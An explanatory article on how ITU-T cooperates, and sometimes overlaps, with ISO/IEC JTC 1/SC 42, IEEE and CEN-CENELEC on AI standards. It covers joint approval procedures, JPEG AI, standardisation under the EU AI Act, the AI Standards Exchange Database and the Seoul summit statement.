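# ITU-T's relations with ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, IEEE and other AI standards bodies

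## The standards bodies and the rules for working together

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and information technology. Its standards arm, ITU-T, brings governments and companies together to write technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. Some of this work now concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Several other bodies also write AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint AI committee. IEEE, an association of engineers, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC also have AI committees. ITU-T's relations with these bodies range from writing documents jointly to openly disputing who should do what.

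A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on requirements, test methods or vocabulary, so that products from different makers work together or buyers can compare them. For example, phones and televisions of different brands can play the same film because their makers follow the video standard HEVC. HEVC has two numbers, H.265 at ITU-T and 23008-2 at ISO and IEC, because the bodies developed it jointly. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

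Each standards body sets its own field in its founding documents, no authority divides subjects among them, and the fields overlap. ITU-T covers telecommunications, while ISO and IEC's joint committee covers information technology, so a model that predicts faults in a mobile network belongs to both fields. Trade law does not assign subjects to particular bodies either. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives international standards a special status, and the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) lists the six principles that decide whether a standard qualifies. These principles concern how a body works, such as its openness, transparency and use of consensus, and more than one body can meet them. One of the six, coherence, weighs against duplicate standards, but the bodies have to agree among themselves how to avoid duplication.

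### Who belongs and who votes

ITU is an organisation of states. Companies and universities can also join ITU-T, propose text and comment on drafts, but only a government can block a Recommendation when a study group meets to approve it. In ISO and IEC, each country has one national body, which may be a government agency or a private association such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). A company that wants a say has to go through its national body.

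ISO and IEC handle information technology together in Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), whose subcommittee SC 42 handles AI. JTC 1 proposed SC 42 in 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). ANSI provides its secretariat. Under the scope published by ISO, SC 42 leads JTC 1's AI programme and guides every other ISO or IEC committee that works on AI applications. Countries that commit to taking part and voting are called P-members. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed 25 P-members for JTC 1 as a whole at its São Paulo plenary in May 2026, including China, Russia, India and the United States. A draft standard passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

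| Body | Members | Who votes | Free to read? | AI remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T | 194 states, plus companies and universities | All may comment; only states can block approval at a meeting | Generally yes | No single AI committee; study groups cover AI in networks, security and multimedia |
| ISO and IEC | One national body per country in each | National bodies, one vote each | Mostly no | Shared, through JTC 1 |
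| SC 42 (under JTC 1) | National bodies that choose to join | National bodies, one vote each | Mostly no | AI in general, and guidance to other ISO and IEC committees |
| IEEE | Individual engineers; companies can join its standards association | Ballot groups of individuals or, for some projects, of companies | Mostly no; some AI ethics standards are free | An AI standards committee and a series on ethical design |
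| CEN and CENELEC | National bodies of EU states and some neighbours | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries in formal votes | Mostly no | A joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose work includes standards for the EU's AI Act |

ITU and IEEE are Category A liaisons to SC 42, a status for outside organisations that take an active part across a committee's work. They can see documents, attend meetings and comment, but they cannot vote. ITU-T has the same status in JTC 1, where Category A liaisons can also propose new standards. ISO and IEC are in turn members of ITU-T as international organisations.

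The difference in price is awkward when two bodies publish the same text, one for free and the other for a fee. In April 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make its basic AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, free to read. ITU's *Resolution 7* (2024) is the standing instruction of ITU-T's governing assembly on relations with ISO and IEC. It invites the director of ITU-T's secretariat to review the agreement with the two bodies and look for a "possible unified approach" to access and publication.

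### The World Standards Cooperation

ITU, ISO and IEC founded the World Standards Cooperation in 2001. It promotes the three bodies' standards, runs workshops and training and, in the words of ITU's *World Standards Cooperation* page, "resolves any outstanding issues regarding cooperation in the technical work". It undertakes to avoid duplication only "as much as possible". The leaders who meet there can agree on a common position or a joint activity and try to mediate, but they do not approve standards, and nothing in ITU's description lets them move a subject from one body to another. Under Resolution 7, too, contacts and methods of coordination "should be mutually agreed".

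A smaller group, the Standardization Programme Coordination Group (SPCG), handles most of the routine coordination. The technical boards of IEC, ISO and ITU-T set it up in 2018. When one body receives a proposal for a new field of work, its staff alert the group. If the members see a common interest, they recommend a way to proceed, such as a joint working group or a shared committee. They have two weeks for the whole process. Under the group's terms of reference, which the three bodies approved, the boards make the decision.

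By January 2025 the SPCG had reviewed 79 proposals, 53 of which interested more than one organisation. It had made 39 recommendations, and the boards had taken up 22 of them (ITU, 2025). The boards did not refuse all of the other 17, since some of the proposals stalled or were absorbed into existing committees. In early 2026 the ISO and IEC boards created a joint committee on digital product passports and, following the SPCG's advice, instructed it to establish liaisons with the relevant ITU-T study groups, according to ISO. The SPCG also keeps an interactive map of who is working on what. In March 2026 ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 82* (2026) "strongly advised" anyone proposing new work to look at the map first, though doing so is still optional.

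### Liaison, collaboration and the two kinds of text

The working rules are in the *Guide for ITU-T and ISO/IEC JTC 1 cooperation*, which ITU-T publishes as Annex A to Recommendation A.23 and JTC 1 publishes as its Standing Document 3. ITU-T approved Recommendation A.23 in June 2014, and ITU (2014) lists it as in force. The arrangement dates from 1988, and by 1996 the two sides had produced more than 150 joint standards, according to ITU-T and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2014). They chose from the start to work within their existing procedures instead of building a new framework, so each body's own rules prevail and the guide explains how to coordinate them.

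Some of its references are out of date. It relies on a JTC 1 supplement to the ISO and IEC rulebook, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced that a single set of directives would replace that supplement from 5 October 2026.

Most of the work of ITU-T and JTC 1 needs no cooperation, but the guide provides two modes for the work that does. Liaison mode is for a subject that interests both bodies but belongs mainly to one. That body writes and publishes the standard, while the other sends delegates and liaison statements (formal letters used to inform, comment or request action) and refers to the standard where necessary. The bodies can also divide a subject between them. For the link between a data terminal and a modem, ITU-T covered the electrical characteristics and the functions of the circuits, while JTC 1 covered the connector and its pin assignments.

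Collaboration mode is for cases where both bodies plan to publish, and it takes one of two forms. In a collaborative interchange, each body keeps its own working group, and the groups exchange results between meetings. This works for straightforward, fairly uncontroversial material, provided enough of the same people attend both groups. In a collaborative team, a single joint group drafts the text and resolves comments. The guide reserves this form for subjects that need long discussion to reach agreement.

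Either method can produce a common text or a twin text. A common text is a single document that both bodies approve and publish with identical wording. In rare cases it contains passages marked as applying to only one of them. Twin texts agree in technical substance but differ in wording, and each body can publish its version when it is ready. Someone then has to keep the two documents aligned through every revision. The guide recommends turning old twin texts into common texts when they come up for an update.

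The ITU-T study group and the JTC 1 subcommittee must agree on the mode, and they can change it later by mutual agreement. For instance, they can move from liaison to collaboration when a project turns out to matter more to the second body than expected.

### One standard from proposal to double publication

If engineers wanted a standard method for testing AI models that predict faults in mobile networks, the work would fit naturally in both SG13, ITU-T's study group for future networks, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

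The work has to enter both programmes. In ITU-T it must come under a Question, which is a study group's defined area of study. In JTC 1 a national body submits a new work item proposal, and the members of SC 42 vote on it. The guide gives this ballot three months, but the 2026 directives cut the period from twelve weeks to eight, according to a briefing by Hamaoka (濱岡, 2026), a Japanese member of the team that maintains them. This is also the time to propose a mode of cooperation. Once the text has gone forward as a Draft International Standard in JTC 1 or entered final review in ITU-T, it is too late to set up a joint team.

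SG13 and SC 42 expect arguments over what counts as a fault, so they choose a collaborative team. They agree on its scope and the bodies it reports to, and appoint one or two convenors. They also appoint one or more editors to keep a single master copy, which prevents conflicting versions. Individual experts may submit papers, but contributions from national bodies and ITU-T members take precedence. The team discusses drafts until it reaches consensus, with an informal poll if necessary, but does not vote on them.

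When the team thinks the draft is mature, the two approval processes start to run side by side:

1. SC 42's national bodies vote on a committee draft for two to four months. SG13's members comment over the same period, and a joint group works through both sets of responses.
2. The text becomes a Draft International Standard. After two months for translation, the national bodies of ISO and IEC vote for three months, and SG13's members comment again.
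3. SG13 meets and gives its consent, meaning that it considers the text ready for approval. The draft must have reached the stage in step 2 by then, and the joint group must deliver the final wording within two months of the meeting.
4. ITU-T opens a four-week "last call". If nobody raises more than a typographical point, the Recommendation is approved.
5. The editor sends the same text to SC 42's secretariat for a last two-month yes-or-no ballot. ISO and IEC can skip this ballot if nobody voted against the draft in step 2.

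Both bodies then publish the text, each under its own number. Not counting drafting, the ballots and the translation period take about eleven months if each takes its minimum time and the last ballot is held. After publication, they handle defects together and should review the text every four or five years.

The timetable is most likely to fail at step 3. Study groups fix their meetings one to two years ahead, and an unplanned second ballot in ISO and IEC can push the final wording past ITU-T's deadline. ITU-T then normally has to start its approval again. In the last two steps, ITU-T approves the text first, so the national bodies can reject a Recommendation that it has already approved. If they do, the guide provides only for consultation between the two sides.

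The last call is part of ITU-T's Alternative Approval Process, which is for texts without regulatory or policy implications. If substantive comments remain, the draft can go to a study group meeting, where opposition from two governments is enough to suspend it. Texts that may have such implications go through the Traditional Approval Process, which requires at least three months of consultation and allows a single government to stop approval. According to the guide, nearly all joint texts are expected to use the alternative process, but not all do. ITU's *Agenda, document allocation and work plan* (2026) for a January meeting records that SG17, the security study group, had agreed to "determine" a framework for age checks as a common text with JTC 1's security subcommittee. Determination is the first step of the traditional process.

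Collaboration can also end before any of this is complete. If SG13 or SC 42 comes to believe the joint project is a mistake, it must raise this with the other immediately. If they cannot resolve it, either may end the collaboration at any time without the other's consent, and both may keep using what they wrote together. They can also keep collaborating but give up the common text, with each publishing its own version.

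### When neither side yields

Suppose instead that SG13 and SC 42 each want to write the fault-prediction standard alone. The guide has no rule for deciding between them. Under the guide, collaboration "may be best" when both bodies plan a standard, but both must consent to it. Both must also consent to liaison mode, in which one of them would have to accept the smaller role. Without agreement, they work independently, and each can publish its own standard.

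An appendix of best practices recommends telling the liaison officers between ITU-T and JTC 1 about problems early, so that they can act as facilitators, though they have no power to rule on disputes. The appendix refers only one kind of dispute to the chief executives of ISO and IEC and the director of ITU-T's secretariat, none of whom has a casting vote. Such a dispute arises when a joint standard needs an organisation to run a register of names or codes, and the bodies' final approvals show that they disagree over which one it should be.

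A dispute over the subject itself could go to the SPCG or to the World Standards Cooperation, but either would again have to persuade both sides. Neither the governments in ITU-T nor the national bodies in ISO and IEC have given anyone the authority to make a binding decision.

The approval rules are probably a stronger check on duplication. Many countries are represented in both bodies, by a government in ITU-T and a national body in SC 42, and both the guide and Resolution 7 call for coordination at national level. Two governments that consider a draft Recommendation a duplicate can suspend it once it comes before a study group meeting, and under the traditional process one government is enough. ITU-T can comment on SC 42 drafts but cannot vote on them, so its supporters would have to persuade enough national bodies to vote a duplicate down.

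## Where ITU-T writes AI standards jointly and where it works apart

ITU-T works with other standards bodies on AI in very different ways. It has written an image format with ISO and IEC, and both sides publish the same text. It mainly exchanges information with SC 42 and IEEE. The EU takes the standards for its AI Act from bodies that do not include ITU-T.

Joint texts seem to be a small part of ITU-T's AI work. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (March 2026) counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in preparation. The report describes the AI work of eight ITU-T study groups and identifies only one project, the image coding system JPEG AI, as joint with ISO and IEC. Its overview is selective, so there may be other joint projects.

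### JPEG AI

JPEG AI compresses still images using neural networks trained on many example images, while the older JPEG format uses fixed mathematical steps that engineers chose. One network turns a picture into a compact set of numbers, which software packs into a file, and another network rebuilds the picture from the file. The JPEG committee, which developed JPEG AI, says it is the first international image coding standard to use this kind of end-to-end learning.

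The core JPEG AI standard specifies how to rebuild the image, so companies can design and improve their own encoders as long as a standard decoder can open the result. The summary in ITU's *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) says files should be much smaller than in today's common formats at the same visual quality, and that computer vision software should also be able to work with the compressed data. Version 1 is for images that people look at.

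The responsible committees are ITU-T's SG21, the study group for multimedia, and ISO/IEC JTC 1's SC 29, the subcommittee for coding pictures, audio and video. They chose a common text, which suits an image format well because a phone built to ITU-T's version has to open files made with the ISO and IEC version.

ITU-T numbers the core JPEG AI system T.840.1, while ISO and IEC number it 6048-1. According to ITU, SG21 consented to the Recommendation on 24 January 2025, and it was approved on 16 March. ISO published *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* (2025) that September, priced at 227 Swiss francs, whereas ITU-T's Recommendations are generally free.

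The two committees have used the same method since. In January 2026 they completed a second part, which ITU also lists as a common text. It covers profiles, which define sets of features for different kinds of device. A further part defines the file format. ISO (2026) published it as ISO/IEC 6048-5, and ITU-T numbers it T.840.5.

This arrangement predates the work on AI. The Joint Photographic Experts Group (JPEG) dates from the 1980s and also wrote the original JPEG standard for both parent organisations. When its members turned to neural networks, they already had a shared group, and the parent organisations were used to approving common texts. ITU-T and SC 42 have no such history, so JPEG AI is weak evidence of how well they could write a standard together.

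### Letters to and from SC 42

ITU-T spreads its AI work over many study groups. SG13, the study group for future networks, maintains an AI standardization roadmap to keep track of what these groups and other organisations are writing. On 12 March 2021 it sent a liaison statement asking recipients to review the roadmap and supply missing or updated information. ITU (2021) lists 23 recipients. Sixteen were groups within ITU, including ten study groups, so the letter was as much about internal coordination as outside relations. The outside recipients included SC 42, SC 29, IEEE and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

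SC 42 replied on 27 July 2021. Each side can learn from such an exchange what the other is working on, but neither has to change its plans. ITU-T published an edition of the roadmap in November 2022 as a supplement to its Y series of Recommendations. Supplements are for information and set no requirements. According to ITU, SG13 was still responsible for the roadmap in March 2026.

ITU-T also has a joint coordination activity on AI, JCA-AI. Under ITU-T's working rules, such an activity helps study groups plan work on a subject they share and gives outside bodies a single point of contact. It does not write Recommendations. SC 29 used this point of contact in April 2024, when it sent JCA-AI a letter about its own AI activities for a meeting in Geneva that July. SC 29 sent the letter for information only and asked for no action (ITU, *LS on SC 29 activities related to AI*, 2024).

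SC 42 writes standards jointly with other committees, but mostly with those in ISO and IEC. In February 2024 its chair, Wael William Diab, described its structure to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024) lists four joint working groups, each with another ISO or IEC committee, on software testing, health informatics, functional safety and natural language processing. SC 42 also had more than 60 liaisons with other committees and organisations.

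The bodies have taken up the same subjects despite their liaison. One example is the environmental impact of AI, including the electricity data centres use to train and run models. SG5, ITU-T's study group for the environment, has a new standard for assessing this impact. SC 42 published a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems in 2025. CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, published its own report that year and is now drafting requirements and guidance for evaluating the impact, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

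These documents need not contradict one another. A technical report surveys a subject and sets no requirements, so SC 42's report could be used alongside ITU-T's standard. ITU-T's standard and the JTC 21 draft overlap more, since both explain how to carry out an assessment. A company that wants to measure the footprint of its AI systems may soon have two methods to choose from.

### IEEE

Besides its liaison with SC 42, IEEE has another route into ISO and IEC. Under a partnership agreement, IEEE and ISO can develop standards jointly, and ISO can adopt standards that IEEE has already finished. In 2021 IEEE published IEEE 7000, a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. In 2022 it became a joint ISO, IEC and IEEE standard, numbered 24748-7000. JTC 1's software engineering subcommittee, SC 7, was responsible for it on the ISO and IEC side.

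IEEE and ITU-T mostly refer to each other's work. ITU-T's rules allow a Recommendation to cite an outside standard as part of its requirements. Its Recommendations on synchronising clocks across telecommunications networks do this with IEEE 1588, which defines a precise timing protocol. This saves ITU-T from writing a second protocol, and IEEE keeps control of the text. On AI, IEEE receives letters such as the one from SG13, and its standards appear in the database that ITU runs with ISO and IEC. IEEE's humanitarian technology programme and ITU have also launched a competition for generative AI tools that meet public needs in the Gambia, Lesotho and Bangladesh, but this is development work and does not produce standards.

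ITU-T and IEEE both have standards on shared machine learning, in which several organisations train a model on their combined data without showing one another the raw records. Hospitals could use it, for example, to train a diagnostic model on data from all their patients. ITU-T's Recommendation F.748.13 and IEEE's standard 2830, both from 2021, each set out a technical framework. The IEEE standard is narrower, covering only systems that process the data inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer's processor. A developer who uses that technique has reason to read both.

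### How Europe writes standards for the AI Act

In Europe, the choice of standards body has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for hiring staff are one example. The requirements are fairly general, and harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. Companies may comply in other ways, but a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

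The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, and JTC 21 is writing them. The request covers ten subjects:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- logging, meaning automatic records of what a system does
- transparency towards users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management at the companies that provide AI systems
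- conformity assessment, meaning checks that a system meets the requirements

JTC 21's working groups draft a text and send it to "enquiry", where the national standards bodies comment and vote on it. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication. Members must then adopt the European standard as a national standard, so the same text applies in all their countries.

After the standard is published, the European Commission checks whether its content matches the Act, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard gains its legal effect only then, when the presumption begins.

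### Adopting texts from ISO and IEC

JTC 21 can draw on international standards under two similar agreements, the Vienna Agreement of 1991 between CEN and ISO and the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between CENELEC and IEC. Both allow the European side to adopt a finished international standard. They also allow parallel development, in which one side leads the drafting and the national bodies vote on the same text at the international and European levels at about the same time. The resulting text is both an international and a European standard. According to Diab, SC 42 had set up a special group on cooperation with CEN and CENELEC by early 2024.

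In 2024 JTC 21 took the unusual step of publishing its internal project list, which appeared in the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). JTC 21's policy, according to the list, was to use international work wherever possible, to speed up delivery and keep European standards from diverging. By then it had adopted SC 42's basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, along with its framework for machine learning systems and its data life cycle standard. It adopted these by putting "EN" in front of the international number. JTC 21 was developing other standards in parallel with SC 42, with ISO in the lead.

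JTC 21 turned down joint development with ISO and IEC on risk management and trustworthiness, which are among the most important subjects in the AI Act, "due to the specificities of the European context", according to ETUC. It had already adopted SC 42's guidance on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, but decided to write its own standard as well. The SC 42 document builds on ISO 31000, a general standard that deals with risks to an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act addresses the risks a product poses to other people. An AI hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants might be a small risk to the company that sells it and a serious one to the applicants.

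The table shows how JTC 21 dealt with six subjects. The middle columns give the position in August 2024, and the last column gives JTC 21's own standard and its status by July 2026.

| Subject | ISO/IEC text | JTC 21's approach to it in 2024 | JTC 21's own standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 23894 | Adopted | prEN 18228, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Management systems | 42001 | Adoption undecided | EN 18286, published in July 2026 |
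| Logging | 24970 | Parallel development | prEN 18229-1, sent to enquiry in May 2026 |
| Transparency | 12792 | Parallel development | prEN 18229-2, in development |
| Bias | TS 12791 | Parallel development | prEN 18283, in development |
| Data quality | 5259 series | Vote in favour of adoption | prEN 18284, in development |

("prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

Quality management is the clearest case of separate work. ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI activities, and any organisation that develops or uses AI can apply it. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have, among other things, a strategy for complying with the Act and a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. A company could follow ISO/IEC 42001 well and still lack some of what Article 17 requires.

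JTC 21 therefore wrote EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In its 2024 project list, JTC 21 described the standard as complementing and building on ISO/IEC 42001, but said that the Commission would not harmonise ISO/IEC 42001 itself. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work, but the certificate alone does not give it the presumption of conformity.

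The European text also moved faster than a joint one. Adam Leon Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the European text had reached enquiry before ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard that JTC 21 was developing in parallel with SC 42. The project list names Smith as editor of both. Experts had reached consensus on the logging text, but its ballot was still a few weeks away. International work did not save time in this case, although JTC 21 had expected it to and the JRC, the Commission's research centre, had made a similar point in 2024.

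### The position in late 2026

The programme as a whole is far behind schedule. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, as what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, the two bodies assigned a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts and allowed standards to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. This saves time, but JTC 21 deals with comments from such an enquiry in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), so objections that fail to stop a text may have to wait for its revision.

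*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

So far one standard has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and its citation in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The others were still in development that month. Catalogue entries list the cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), for publication in January 2027 and the logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), for 30 May 2027. If the logging standard is on time and its citation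 also takes three months, companies will have about three months to apply it before the first high-risk rules take effect.

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points companies to a code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the same presumption of conformity.

A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman that private bodies were writing standards with far-reaching effects and that the Commission had done too little to keep the process transparent and inclusive. In a decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted that the Commission reviews the content of the standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the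 standards bodies for more transparency.

### Whether ITU-T has a way in

ITU-T has no comparable route. Under the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation, only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce harmonised standards. Following an ITU-T Recommendation on AI security may help a company meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the company would have to demonstrate compliance itself.

JTC 21 could still draw on ITU-T's work. According to Portail Qualité, its scope includes considering standards from "other relevant organisations", though the only examples given are JTC 1 and its subcommittees. The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements cover only ISO and IEC, so they provide no parallel vote on an ITU-T draft. The most practical route would probably be for ITU-T to develop a common text with JTC 1, which JTC 21 could adopt like any other ISO/IEC standard. The adopted standard would have legal effect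 under the Act only if the Commission had requested it and it was cited in the Official Journal.

These rules may change. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the one from 2012, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists "designated SDOs" (standards development organisations) among the proposal's main subjects. Adach works for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source software and expects open source organisations to benefit from the proposal.

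## The shared database and the AI standards summits

ITU, ISO and IEC also have joint AI projects that do not produce standards. Since 2024 they have opened a public database of AI standards, held two summits and convened a group on deepfakes. These projects let the bodies follow one another's plans and take a common position in public, but each still decides for itself what to standardise.

### Where the idea came from

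In September 2024 governments at the United Nations adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. ITU describes its AI Standards Exchange Database as a response to Articles 58 to 60 of the Compact. ITU's 2025 report *AI Standards for Global Impact* says these articles proposed an "AI Standards Exchange", but their text, which appears in the United Nations' *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, does not mention one. In Article 58, governments call on standards bodies to collaborate on interoperable AI standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights. Article 59 concerns linguistic and cultural diversity in AI systems, and Article 60 encourages partnerships on training and on access to models, data and computing power.

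The exchange was the idea of a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report published in the same month as the Compact, the United Nations advisers recommended an exchange with three tasks:

- keeping a register of definitions and of the standards by which people can test AI systems
- discussing how good these standards are and how the bodies write them
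- finding subjects that still lack a standard

In their report, the advisers counted 117 AI standards from ITU, ISO and IEC, and IEEE by June 2024. They found that people used terms such as fairness, safety and transparency without agreed definitions. They wanted standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and scientists to discuss the existing standards together, and did not want the UN to add more. IEEE (2025) credits this report, not the Compact, with prompting the database.

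ITU, ISO and IEC proposed the database at their first AI standards summit, in New Delhi in October 2024, and promised it by 2025. ITU led the work, and the database opened on 11 July 2025 at AI for Good, ITU's annual AI meeting in Geneva. Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of ITU-T's secretariat, called it "a real fast-track operation", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025).

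The database is narrower than the exchange the UN advisers had in mind. It lists standards, which is part of the first task. Users can also use it to look for gaps in the standards, but ITU does not describe it as including agreed definitions or a forum for debating the standards.

### What the database contains

Each record has three groups of fields. The first gives the title, the standards body and committee responsible, an abstract, the document type, the date, whether the document is in force or a draft, and a web link. The second describes how people use the AI. The third covers other attributes, such as whether open-source code is available.

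The second group is the most unusual. For example, the record for a standard on AI that looks for tumours in X-rays could give healthcare as the "industry vertical", reading scans as the human activity that the AI automates, and medical imaging as the application area. It could also describe a hospital that uses such a system and link to more information. A hospital manager who has never heard of SC 42 or SG21 could therefore find the standard by starting from the job the software does.

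The database holds links rather than the documents themselves. ITU says each link leads to a page where the user can download the document or find out how to buy it. With a common text such as JPEG AI, a user who follows a link to the ISO version may pay for wording that ITU-T usually publishes for free.

At launch the database had more than 700 entries from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical protocols. By June 2026 ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database* page gave a total of more than 870. Both totals include drafts and technical reports as well as published standards, so neither is a count of finished standards. They may also count some texts twice, if a common text has separate records under its ITU-T and ISO/IEC numbers.

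The increase also doesn't show how quickly the bodies are writing new standards, because some of it may come from new contributors. In *AI for Good 2026*, Seizo Onoe (2026), the director of ITU-T's secretariat, listed seven contributors as of July 2026: the original five, the European telecommunications body ETSI and South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA). Any other standards body can apply through an online form.

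CEN and CENELEC are not on Onoe's list, although their joint committee is writing the standards for the EU's AI Act. A company preparing for the Act would probably have to look for those standards elsewhere, such as in the AI Standards Hub, a British project that is also a partner in ITU's database. The hub's *Standards Database* covers more than 500 standards, including at least one CEN draft. At the launch, Jamoussi said ITU had talked with the hub about how to avoid duplicating its work, but both catalogues still exist.

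ITU also planned a coordination committee of representatives from the contributing bodies. It would oversee the database's governance, decide which fields a record needs and make sure the bodies keep their entries up to date. In 2025 ITU still described the committee in the future tense. It may have started work since, but its remit covers only the database, and the bodies that write the standards keep control of them.

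### A search for health standards

Jamoussi demonstrated the database at the launch by searching for AI in health. The database had filters for international standards and for the human activity that the AI automates. Selecting IEEE as the standards body narrowed the results to three standards.

A search like this is useful to someone about to propose a new project. An SC 42 expert with an idea for a health standard could find the three IEEE documents in a few minutes, read their abstracts and contact the committee that wrote them. Drafts are especially useful to find because two committees can adjust their plans more easily before either has published.

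The search does not show whether any of the three standards overlaps with one from ITU or ISO, and none of the fields that ITU describes records whether one standard duplicates, complements or contradicts another. Two documents under the same heading might cover different things, such as the accuracy of a diagnostic model and the format of the patient data it uses. The user has to open the documents and compare them, and may have to buy some first. For example, a developer who missed the narrower scope of IEEE's standard on shared machine learning could mistake it for a rival of ITU-T's, or choose the wrong one.

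An empty result is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nobody has written a standard on the subject, or that the responsible body has not submitted its standard. This will remain a serious weakness for committees looking for gaps until more bodies contribute.

Speakers at the launch disagreed mildly about how much the database would achieve. Onoe said it gave a full picture of the field and would help standards bodies coordinate. Paul Gaskell, a British government official, pointed to the AI Standards Hub, whose users had reported that its catalogue improved their understanding of AI standards. Those reports are some evidence that such databases help people find and understand standards, but not that they lead committees to drop or merge projects.

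According to Digital Watch, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that the number of standards, some of which might overlap, often confused governments and companies. As well as the database, he wanted regular meetings at which the bodies would discuss their standards, take in feedback from users and reduce the overlap. This is close to the second task that the UN advisers had proposed. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, called the database a "stepping stone" and said that people would judge the bodies by the real effects of their standards.

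The database would probably do more to prevent duplication if committees had to search it before starting work. ISO's advice to check for existing work concerns a different tool, the SPCG's map, and ITU's descriptions of the database include no similar advice or requirement.

### The summits in New Delhi and Seoul

The UN advisers had also suggested an AI standards summit that ITU, ISO, IEC and IEEE could lead jointly, with a follow-up every year. ITU organised the New Delhi summit with ISO and IEC during the World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly, which sets ITU-T's programme every four years. techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, called the next summit the first, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) counts New Delhi as the 2024 edition.

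The second summit was a separate event in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, organised by the same three bodies and hosted by the Korean Agency for Technology and Standards. Metzger had explained in July that IEC's members would choose their own national delegations so that they could bring people from outside the standards world. The sessions covered risk management and regulation, how to check that products conform to standards, cybersecurity, and the needs of emerging economies.

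Published attendance figures differ. On the opening day, ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced that more than 300 participants from 65 countries would attend. Sustainable AI Coalition's *A look back at the AI Standards Summit (December 2-3)* repeats these numbers as the final count. In January 2026, ITU reported about 270 participants from 49 countries. ITU's figures are probably more reliable because they were published after the event, while ISO's were a forecast.

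### The Seoul Statement

The main result of the summit was the Seoul Statement, which IEC, ISO and ITU issued on the first morning. It contains four commitments. The three bodies take joint responsibility for all of them, but do not assign any to a particular committee or official. They also set no deadlines and no measures of progress. Some of the commitments would be easier to check than others:

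1. The bodies will "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions" when they develop standards. In other words, they will consider how AI affects people and society as well as how well it works. To check this, an outsider would need to know what committees must now do differently, such as consulting the people an AI system affects. The Statement does not specify any such step.
2. They will deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other. A few workshops might be enough to fulfil this. An accompanying sentence adds that committees should consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, but it does not explain how.
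3. They will strengthen an inclusive community of people who develop and apply AI standards. A baseline was available, since ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, had said in July that developing countries made up more than a third of SC 42's participants. The bodies could have promised to raise that share, but they set no target.
4. They will improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI training and skills. This should be the easiest to measure, because the bodies could count courses and the people who complete them. Again, they set no target.

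ITU describes the Statement as a set of principles and priority actions for turning broad visions into "concrete steps", but the Statement contains few such steps beyond its principles. The earlier New Delhi summit had less ceremony and produced a more concrete promise to create a database by a set date.

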